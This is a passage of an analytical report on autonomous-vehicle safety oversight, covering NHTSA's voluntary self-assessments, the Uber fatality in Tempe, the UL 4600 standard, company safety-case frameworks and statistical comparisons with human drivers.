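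This arrangement works only where a standard exists. When companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads, NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Starting in 2016, it developed a substitute, the voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA), a public report in which a company describes its approach to ADS safety.

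### The 12 safety elements

NHTSA published its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016. According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, NHTSA planned to ask developers for self-assessments, which it expected to be voluntary but might later require. According to a press report on the website of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, former transportation secretary Anthony Foxx said officials had been considering a requirement before Donald Trump's election. The Trump administration then argued that it had no power to impose one.

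In September 2017 NHTSA replaced the policy with new guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which lists 12 safety elements for a company to address. Five of them concern how the system drives and how the company checks it:

- system safety, meaning the engineering process for finding and controlling hazards
- the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions the system is built for
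- the detection of objects and events, and the response to them
- fallback, or what the vehicle does when something goes wrong
- validation methods, such as simulation and road tests.

The other seven are the interface with people, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, the vehicle's behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and training, and compliance with federal, state and local laws.

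A safety case should cover most of these subjects too, but NHTSA asks for much less about each one. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* suggests "summary information", for example on crashworthiness. In 2018 NHTSA told the officials who approve government paperwork that it expected a high-level summary, separate from a company's underlying documents. NHTSA slides from June 2019 describe the VSSA as a way for companies to "showcase their approach to safety, without revealing IP" (intellectual property).

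In its report, a company may therefore leave out its test results, failure rates, list of hazards and any weaknesses it knows about. NHTSA also lets companies test their cars without publishing a report. It does not approve the reports, and the NTSB found that the guidance gave no way to judge whether a company's safety processes were adequate.

Even so, NHTSA estimates that a VSSA takes about 600 hours to prepare, more than five times the extra work that the FDA expected an infusion pump's safety case to require.

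### What Aurora disclosed about fallback

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published the third edition of its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* in 2022. The report is about 60 pages long and is quite specific about the operational design domain. In December 2022 Aurora operated its vehicles in Pennsylvania, California and Texas, on roads with speed limits of 25 to 75 mph, by day and night, in light to medium rain and snow. It halted self-driving tests in conditions such as heavy fog or ice if it had safety concerns.

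The report contains less about fallback. Aurora explains that the software, sensors and computer continuously check themselves for faults. If a check fails, a fault management system assesses how serious the problem is and selects a response, such as stopping on the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. Critical parts have separate backups, which Aurora says have "a very small risk" of failing at the same time for the same reason. At that stage a human operator still took over when a fault occurred, and Aurora was working towards trucks that could handle faults without one.

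A safety case for a truck with nobody on board would need something more like this (the details are invented for illustration):

- Claim: if any single part fails on the approved highways, the truck will stop in a safe place without human help.
- Sub-claims: the truck detects every dangerous fault in time; enough working equipment remains to steer and brake; and there is somewhere safe to stop.
- Argument: engineers listed the ways each part can fail, caused each failure deliberately on a test track, and found no single cause that disables both a part and its backup.
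- Evidence: the list of failures, the result of every test including the bad ones, failure rates from the fleet, and a survey of stretches of highway that have no shoulder.

Aurora describes the mechanism but gives no failure rates or test results for it, so a reader cannot tell how small "very small" is. The same description could fit trucks with very different risks. Suppose a truck has two computers, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and needs one minute to stop after losing one. If the failures are independent, the truck will lose both computers within that minute about once in three billion hours. If 1% of each computer's failures have a shared cause, such as overheating, that disables both at once, the truck will lose both about once in a million hours, or 3,000 times as often.

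When Aurora does give numbers, they often measure effort. For example, its software made more than two million unprotected left turns in simulation before it tried one on a road, but Aurora does not say how many of the simulated turns went wrong.

None of this breaks NHTSA's guidance, which asked only for a summary. Aurora was also writing real safety cases, and promised not to launch driverless trucks until it had completed the safety case for them. The public could learn from the VSSA that this safety case would exist, but could not use the VSSA to judge whether its argument was sound.

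### How many companies filed, and what they filed

Companies were slow to publish self-assessments. In late 2017, Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* said that only Waymo, Google's sister company, had published a report, and that the report read more like a marketing brochure than a detailed assessment. Six companies had published one by November 2018. A year later, the NTSB counted 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone.

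By 2020 the number of self-assessments had reached 23, compared with 66 permit holders, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The article quotes NTSB investigator Ensar Becic calling some reports "quite detailed and technical" and others "marketing brochures". The NTSB said the reports were uneven because the system was voluntary, the guidance lacked detail and nobody assessed the submissions.

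Outsiders had the same trouble comparing the reports. EE Times Europe's *AV Safety-Report Scorecard Reveals Gaps in Information* (2021) points out that NHTSA does not require companies to report any specific data or use a standard format. If one company reports miles driven and another reports simulated left turns, nobody can tell which has the safer vehicle.

The findings of these reviews are consistent, but they are mostly counts and overall impressions. A more useful study would record, for each of the 12 elements, whether a company offered a measurable claim, a result, or only a description.

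It is also hard to establish how often companies update their reports. Aurora had produced three editions by 2022, and Uber revised its 2018 report in 2020. But NHTSA's index lists companies without dates, so it does not show which reports describe the vehicles now on the road.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS) was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph, with an Uber employee behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's data and cameras.

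The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so the response was left to the operator. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

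The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

Uber had made several decisions that a competent reviewer might have questioned before the crash:

- The software did not consider that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be crossing the road, although operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.
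- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving without fully replacing it. This broke no federal standard, because no standard required emergency braking.
- In autumn 2017 Uber went from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars.
- A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

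A safety case for these tests would have had to claim that the operator would notice whatever the software missed. Uber already had evidence against that claim in those 18 operators, but it had no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

Uber had not published a VSSA either. It submitted its first on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash, and resumed road tests that December. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) notes that Uber discussed how to measure safety performance, a topic earlier reports had barely mentioned.

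### The recommendations, and NHTSA's refusal

In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate the self-assessments and determine whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including a way to monitor its operators. At the hearing, board member Jennifer Homendy accused NHTSA of failing to regulate properly, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

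The request for evaluation is the more important of the two. If NHTSA had required a report without evaluating it, Uber could have submitted a summary in 2017 that mentioned none of the decisions listed above. An evaluator could have asked how many people sat in each car and who watched the recordings.

In March 2020, James Owens, NHTSA's acting head, declined both requests. He wrote that the agency was not aware of any consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety (NHTSA, 2020). He called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to revisit the recommendations once there was more agreement.

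There was no agreement on some questions, such as how well a car should recognise pedestrians. The NTSB accepted this and concluded that someone therefore had to judge a company's safeguards as a whole. Some risks, such as a lone operator looking at her phone, can also be recognised without an agreed measure of machine vision. NHTSA could more plausibly have objected that it had too few skilled people to judge the reports, but Owens did not make that argument.

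NHTSA asked the NTSB to record NHTSA's reply as acceptable, but the board recorded it as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). The comments responded to NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), in which the agency asked the public about future oversight and listed voluntary self-assessment and mandatory disclosure as options.

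The board also gave an example of why someone should check what companies write. The operator of a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas had told NHTSA that trained attendants would always be able to take control. When the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

NHTSA had reasons for its voluntary approach besides the lack of consensus. Heidi King, the agency's deputy head, defended it in 2018 as a way to keep an open mind about a technology that was still developing. A compulsory form might also have focused attention on the wrong measures. Requiring companies to report miles driven, for example, would have encouraged them to drive easy miles on empty roads.

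VSSAs are also public, unlike pump makers' safety cases and carmakers' security files, so a competitor or journalist can point out what is missing. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* finds that the reports have generally become more informative and calls BMW's one of the most thorough.

This is a reasonable defence of asking companies to publish something, but it does not explain why NHTSA could not also have read confidential documents and judged them, as the FDA does. Publicity also gives companies an incentive to sound reassuring, and NHTSA's stated aims for the VSSA include building public trust but not finding mistakes. Some of the improvement came only under pressure. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that Uber promised to disclose more after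 the NTSB said its policies had contributed to the Tempe crash.

NHTSA has, however, required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, considers the data too poor to monitor safety continuously. Better data would help, but companies file these reports after a crash, and the NTSB wanted someone to examine a company's safeguards before one.

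### VSSAs in 2026

The programme still exists. In August 2026, NHTSA's online index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies, including Waymo, Aurora, Zoox and Nvidia, with a note that a listing did not mean federal approval. Federal clearance to collect the reports runs until April 2028. But NHTSA seems to expect little from the programme. In its renewal request, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), it cut its estimate of the number of reports from 20 to four.

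NHTSA still listed the NTSB's two recommendations from the Tempe investigation as open in June 2026, more than six years after the board made them. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information. By June 2026, some companies had published outlines of their safety cases, and some governments had begun to require safety cases.

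The index is also incomplete. It doesn't include BMW's report, which the Eno Center had praised, and NHTSA has removed the links for nine companies, including Uber, because they no longer worked.

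## UL 4600 and the safety cases that self-driving companies published, 2018 to 2026

While NHTSA was asking companies for summaries, engineers were writing a standard that requires a full safety argument. On 26 April 2018, five weeks after the Tempe crash, Mike Wagner gave a talk at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards body. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers on the safety of autonomous systems. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, standards manager Deborah Prince then approached Wagner about a joint project. That project produced UL 4600, which was published on 1 April 2020. Its lead technical contributor was Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and Edge Case Research's chief technology officer.

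### Standards written for a car with a driver

Many carmakers already wrote safety cases under ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctioning electronics. Engineers who use it rate a hazard partly by its "controllability". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain this as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. If the power steering fails on a quiet street, most drivers can turn the wheel harder and pull over, so the fault gets a milder rating. That reasoning doesn't work for a car with nobody at the wheel. Engineers were still looking for a substitute in June 2026, when *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposed considering, among other things, what other road users can reasonably expect the vehicle to do.

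A self-driving car can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned, as when Uber's software misjudged a pedestrian in Tempe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Machine learning also fits poorly into a process built around written requirements, because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing out each rule it should follow.

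By 2020 a developer could therefore follow several standards, each covering part of the problem, and still have no overall reason to believe the vehicle was safe. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* calls UL 4600 an "umbrella framework" for the others. Developers can keep using ISO 26262, but they have to show how it contributes to the safety of the complete vehicle, including the maintenance, data links and other services the vehicle depends on.

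### What UL 4600 requires

The first edition of Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires developers to write a safety case. It specifies a few documents they must produce, such as a hazard log, but lets them choose how to find hazards and design the vehicle.

Most of UL 4600's 281 pages are lists of "prompts", things a developer might forget. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt has one of four grades, from mandatory to recommended, and a developer can skip topics that do not apply. Koopman compared the approach to the FDA's for infusion pumps, which also gives makers lists of example hazards.

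Under UL 4600's prompts about perception, a developer that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough must support the claim with at least two numbers, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). One is the rate of false negatives, or real objects that the system misses, such as a cyclist whom the car may then hit. The other is the rate of false positives, or "ghost" objects that are not there, which may make the car brake and be hit from behind. UL 4600 does not set a maximum for either rate.

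UL 4600 doesn't limit the overall risk either. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, which leaves the definition to the people writing the case. The standard does strongly advise them to add up the risks. A thousand hazards that each cause a death once in a billion hours may look negligible individually, but together they cause a death about once in a million hours.

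The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it also leaves out the kind of testing that led to it. Uber's car in Tempe was a prototype with an operator who was supposed to be watching. A company that fully complied with UL 4600 would still need its own argument that its operators stay alert.

### The panel and the assessor

A panel of 31 experts from North America, Europe and Asia voted to approve UL 4600 after receiving hundreds of comments. Mobility Engineering lists members from the developers Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, the manufacturers Intel and Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, several universities, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group.

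Developers thus helped to write the rules for judging their own work. It would be unfair to blame them for the missing risk limits, because nobody else had an agreed limit to offer. Weeks earlier, NHTSA had turned down the NTSB's recommendations because it knew of no consensus on how to evaluate developers' safety information. UL 4600 supplied part of that consensus, since the panel agreed on what a complete safety case should cover.

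The assessment is the weaker part of UL 4600. Experts on the development team judge the technical substance of the case in what the standard now calls a self-assessment. Koopman's FAQ describes the independent review that follows as mainly an audit of whether the case is complete and each claim can be traced to its evidence. The people best placed to say that a test proves nothing are therefore colleagues of the people who ran it. An independent assessor who did only the minimum could repeat the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave found in military audits.

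The assessor may also be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The final report states how far the case conforms to the standard, but it does not have to describe the case's contents. The company receives no certificate and does not have to announce the result, so "the only people that know about it are the people in the room", as Koopman put it.

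UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It added self-driving trucks and was still the latest edition in mid-2026. *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), published by the same standards body under its newer name, ULSE, reported that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard.

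### Indicators that can show a claim is false

UL 4600's most useful addition to the method may be the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows the developer when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true or never was. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes indicators from evidence. Engineers mostly collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, but they use indicators to keep checking for signs that the claim is wrong after the vehicle is on the road.

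Suppose a trucking company claims that its trucks will hit a stopped vehicle no more than once in 100 million miles (the numbers here are invented). The company bases this on estimates that a truck comes across a vehicle stopped in its lane once in 10,000 miles and fails to avoid one in 10,000 of them. In its first 100,000 miles, the fleet should meet about ten stopped vehicles. If it meets 50, the company can learn before a truck has hit anything that the first estimate is badly wrong, and that it should expect a collision every 20 million miles, five times as often as it claimed.

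The second estimate is much harder to check, because the failure should happen only once in 10,000 attempts. Fifty successful stops provide almost no evidence for that rate, and the fleet would need about 30,000 successful stops to provide good evidence. The company could instead track a more frequent event that tends to come before a failure, such as the truck detecting a stopped vehicle late. Wagner and Carlan call such measures "leading" indicators, and crashes and deaths "lagging" ones.

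Developers also have to explain why a given indicator matters. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, found in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that developers had plenty of example indicators to choose from, but that the reasoning behind them often remained implicit. They proposed a standard form of argument for indicators, and further indicators to check whether the first ones work as expected.

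When an indicator crosses its limit, the company may have to take its whole fleet off the road while it finds the cause. Wagner and Carlan admit that it is difficult to design a process that weighs safety against keeping the service running. FDA reviewers can compare a pump maker's argument with complaints from hospitals, but under UL 4600 the developer monitors itself. It also loses money whenever it responds to an alarm.

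### Uber publishes its goals

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, published a safety case framework on 16 July 2019, before UL 4600 was finished. A safety case framework is a template that sets out the claims a company intends to support. Anyone could copy Uber's framework, which used Goal Structuring Notation. Wagner and Carlan describe Uber's group as the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. A team from their own company, Edge Case Research, had reviewed the framework before publication.

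Safety engineers discussed Uber's Safety Case Framework on a mailing list within days. Martyn Thomas, in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (2019), objected that Uber had not begun to tackle the hardest problems, which were deciding how safe a car needs to be and how to prove that it is that safe. He wanted Uber to work through one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, in full detail.

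In the same discussion, Bruce Hunter (2019) noticed that the diagram left out the reasoning that connects goals to sub-goals. One goal was that over-the-air software updates would shorten the time a car is vulnerable to attack. Hunter replied that an update could endanger the car as much as an intrusion. Publishing the diagram let an outsider find a possible conflict in a few days from the goals alone.

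BJ Martin (2019) thought Uber deserved more credit. No regulator had forced it to publish, and Martin felt other developers had only written marketing material for NHTSA. Thomas and Martin were both right. Uber had revealed more of its thinking than its competitors had, but it had revealed nothing that would help anyone decide whether its cars were safe.

Academic researchers later compared Uber's framework with UL 4600 and calculated how much of the standard it satisfied, although Uber had never said that the framework conformed. Such a comparison can reveal topics that a company missed, but it can't show whether the framework's claims are true, because the framework includes no evidence.

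### One branch of Aurora's framework

Aurora bought Uber's self-driving group in 2021 and took over its framework. Nat Beuse, who had been Uber's head of safety and a member of the UL 4600 panel, became Aurora's vice-president of safety. Aurora (2021) published the top four levels of claims that August, divided among five principles: the vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, resilient and continuously improving, and the company should be trustworthy.

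Beuse and a colleague later gave an example from below those four levels. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, describe a branch that runs like this:

- Top claim: Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
- Claim G5: the company is trustworthy.
- Claim G5.1.1.1.3, several steps further down: Aurora continually reviews the prevailing industry standards and best practices, and documents how it adheres to them.
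- Evidence: this "might include" a procedure for finding new standards, and a library of standards with records of how Aurora conforms to each.

The published details go no further than "might include", so a reader cannot open the library, see which standards Aurora decided not to follow, or find out why. Beuse and Lieu deliberately left the names of the standards out of the claim so that Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. This suits a company whose technology changes quickly, but it also means the claim would remain true if Aurora chose its standards badly.

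Other claims are more concrete. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), for example, quotes claim G1.4.1.4.2, that only qualified operators can access the vehicles and their keys. An auditor could test this in an afternoon by comparing the key log with the training records.

Aurora makes a safety case from the framework by selecting the claims that apply to a particular vehicle and use, then gathering evidence for each. A case for trucks with an operator on board includes the claim about keys. A case for trucks without one omits it and adds others, for instance that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault. According to Aurora (2022), the case for driving with an operator had about 200 claims, the case for driving without one had almost 500, and a third case, for driverless vehicles that customers own and run, had about 550. The increase from 200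 to 500 gives a rough idea of how much a company relies on the operator.

Aurora assigns each claim to a team to produce the evidence, then assesses whether that evidence is good enough. A board of its senior leaders and executives can approve the completed safety case, attach conditions or reject it. The board's members have the power to stop a launch, but they have also promised one to investors and customers.

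Beuse and Lieu argue that governments should not make safety cases compulsory, because companies would write them to satisfy inspectors and the exercise would turn into box-ticking. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows that this can happen. But a voluntary system doesn't make an unwilling company look for its own weaknesses. Uber had no formal safety plan when it was testing in Tempe. Beuse and Lieu also say that every company should openly share its safety case, which would go much further than sharing a framework. Aurora followed its framework with a *Driverless Safety Report* in March 2025.

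### Waymo asks what makes a safety case believable

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo tests its cars. The 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo explains how the company turns those tests into a safety case. The safety case's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable. Under that goal, Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors, those that come from how it drives, and those that come from running the service.

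UL 4600 lets developers define "safe" for themselves, so a developer could choose easy criteria and meet them. Waymo argues that a safety case must therefore justify each acceptance criterion, show that the criteria together are sufficient, and show that the methods behind the evidence are credible. Waymo calls this the Case Credibility Assessment.

One of the company's methods is a simulated test in which another road user does something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of the car. Waymo compares how well its software avoids the collision with how well a model of a sober, attentive human driver would. Applied to this test, the credibility assessment would ask roughly the following:

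- Is an attentive driver the right comparison, and is the passing score high enough?
- What does the test leave out? It covers conflicts that somebody else starts, while the car is in full working order. Other methods have to cover conflicts that Waymo's car starts, and driving with a damaged sensor.
- Does the simulator predict what would happen on a real road?
- Do the scenarios represent the streets where the cars will drive?
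- Did Waymo's staff follow the procedure, and do they correct it when they learn something new?

Some of this is a confidence argument of the kind Hawkins recommends. To answer the first two questions, the company must also argue for its own definition of success. A British nuclear operator has less need to do so because the law already requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

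The question about simulators is hard for the whole industry, which relies on simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to stage. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that ISO had issued a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy. An assessor could use it to check one part of a safety case like Waymo's against a standard the company did not write.

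Favarò and colleagues developed the credibility assessment before Waymo had a formal safety case, and they hoped publishing it would ease worries about confirmation bias, on which they cite Leveson. The idea resembles registering a medical trial, where researchers announce what they will measure before they see the results, so they cannot quietly switch to a measure that makes the drug look better. Announcing the method in advance limits a company's room to rationalise, but Waymo would also have to announce the passing scores to get the full benefit.

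*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves new software, a new vehicle or a new city. One of them, "impeded progress", covers cars that stop or slow down where they should not. Waymo compares the predicted rate of such events with a target, and pays particular attention to stops near high-speed routes and to delays for other vehicles. The paper does not give the target rate.

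The paper gives none of the targets, although it refers readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of them. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum scores. That is a good reason not to propose a number for the whole industry, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish its own numbers, which it must have to apply the criteria.

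Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that no self-driving company had publicly shared this much detail about its safety processes before. It also outlines who makes the decision to deploy, which involves a steering committee and a safety board within the company.

### The Open Autonomy framework

In 2024 Edge Case Research published a framework that any developer could adapt. Its top claim is that "the autonomous driver is safe enough" to operate in the stated conditions. Three branches support this claim: the organisation has a sound safety culture ("Live It Right"), the vehicle is safe by design ("Engineer It Right"), and the company deals with hazards that turn up on the road ("Operate It Right").

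No developer can prove before launch that its vehicles are safer than human drivers, because the proof would take far more driving than it has done. Wagner and Carlan therefore base the decision to launch on a combination of careful engineering, testing, safety culture and feedback from the road. The third branch is essential because a company that launches on incomplete proof has to keep checking whether that decision was right.

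They also want safety cases to be "live", with software that detects when a design change or a new test result undermines a claim. They expect developers to need time to get there. When a vehicle's software changes every few weeks, it is hard to see how else anyone could keep 500 claims up to date.

Edge Case Research made nine levels of the argument public, compared with Aurora's four, and invited readers to send in reasons the claims might fail. It kept the templates for the supporting documents private. By then the company had helped write the standard, reviewed Uber's framework, and built tools and a catalogue of indicators for developers. It has real expertise, but it also benefits when more companies adopt the method.

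Wagner and Carlan show that the Uber, Aurora and Waymo approaches all fit within their three branches. The structures still differ a good deal, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) attributes partly to UL 4600, because the standard gives neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument. Maibaum and colleagues had warned that regulators would face a different kind of argument from every company. This has begun to happen with self-driving cars, even among companies that draw on the same standard.

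### What stays private, and who gets to check

A safety case framework lists what a company would have to show, while a completed safety case includes the test results that show it for a particular vehicle in a particular place. Uber and Aurora published frameworks, and Favarò and colleagues called their 2023 work "a methods paper, not a results paper". An outsider who reads all of these documents can notice that a claim is missing, but can't tell whether the claims they contain are false.

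Companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence private. A completed case would show competitors how the sensors and software work, and its cybersecurity part would help attackers. UL 4600 therefore lets a developer keep the entire case private. Waymo has argued for showing safety cases to the authorities, and its *A Blueprint for AV Safety* says they could give regulators an "unprecedented line of sight" into why a company thinks its system is ready. In 2021 Waymo proposed that regulation begin with developers certifying their own safety cases.

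Showing a safety case to a regulator in confidence works well if the regulator has the skill to judge it and the power to reject it, as the FDA does with pumps. Self-certification is a much weaker check because the company has already made the decision. Public scrutiny is limited because few people have time to read thousands of documents, but it lets rival engineers, academics and journalists, who do not depend on the company for their jobs, examine the case. Hunter needed only a few days to question one of Uber's goals.

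Companies also keep more secret than they need to. They could publish a passing score for stranded cars, or a list of the indicators that crossed their limits in the past year and what the company did about each, without helping anyone copy a sensor or break into a vehicle.

An outside audit can make up for some of what the public cannot see, as when a financial auditor reads a company's books and publishes an opinion. Edge Case Research took an early step by reviewing Uber's framework, but it examined the template, not a finished case with its evidence. Favarò and colleagues (2025) note that Gatik, which runs self-driving delivery trucks, has announced a framework for assessing its safety case. Such an audit is more useful if the auditor examines the evidence as well as the procedures, and if the company publishes the problems the auditor found. A statement that a case conforms to UL 4600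 would reveal little on its own, because the standard lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless cars. Outsiders can use it to check how the cars have performed, even though they cannot read Waymo's argument that the cars were safe enough to deploy.

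## Being safer than a human driver as the test, 2016 to 2026

UL 4600 lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The simplest test is whether a self-driving car does less harm than human drivers. Anyone can understand this test, and outsiders can check it against crash records. It resembles the FDA's test for infusion pumps, except that the comparison is with a human driver instead of an older pump.

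### The German commission

Engineers call this criterion positive risk balance. It owes much of its influence to a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. The 14 members, led by a former constitutional judge, included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). One is that the state should not license automated vehicles unless they are expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission also held that some unavoidable risk is no reason to keep them off the road if the balance is clearly positive.

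The commission did not think a better average safety record was enough. Its rules put the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations". They require the technology to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, which is close to the British ALARP rule. When an accident is unavoidable, the car's programming must not offset one victim against another, and the people who create the risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating it.

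*Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper, defines positive risk balance partly as having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. But it defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the white paper could have made the link between positive risk balance and safety clearer.

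A vehicle can meet either criterion and fail the other. A fleet that halved road deaths but often failed to recognise people in wheelchairs would have a positive risk balance, but most people would call the risk to wheelchair users unreasonable. A slow shuttle on a campus where human drivers almost never hurt anyone might be slightly more dangerous than those drivers and still pose a risk that everyone there would accept.

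Regulators have tended to define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for what is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds this combination in United Nations and European Union rules, and finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything that net accident statistics leave out.

It seems best to treat the comparison with human drivers as one requirement among several. Waymo takes this approach with its twelve release criteria, and the criterion on impeded progress applies to a stopped car whether or not anyone hits it.

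### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started from the American rate of road deaths, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only an e^-3, or about 5%, chance of causing none over that distance. A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the human one. If it causes one death, it needs about 435 million miles to show the same. Human drivers would cause about 4.74 deaths over that distance, and the chance of one or none is e^-4.74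 × (1 + 4.74), again about 5%.

One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would still have about a 78% chance of causing at least one death over that distance and so failing the test.

Small improvements take much more driving to demonstrate. In five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43. The fleet would have to drive about that far to have an even chance of showing that the difference isn't luck.

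Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Developers would need other evidence before launch, and a safety case is one way to organise it.

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so a self-driving car's injury crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers much sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers where it operates have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, fewer than 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be as strong evidence about injury crashes as 275 million miles without a death would be about deaths. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could be good at avoiding minor injuries and bad at avoiding fatal ones.

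### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has now driven far enough for a serious comparison with human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the newest results, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo (2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had roughly 1,025 over the same distance.

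Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They take Waymo's crashes from reports it must file under federal rules, and publish the list so that others can repeat the work. They count every qualifying crash, whoever was at fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts it to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because a taxi fleet spends much of its time in busy areas, where people crash more often. The benchmark covers only surface streets, not freeways.

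Waymo raises the figure for human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, based on its figures to March 2026. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, where its advantage is larger.

The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. These are Waymo's counts of injury crashes to March 2026, after 220.6 million miles:

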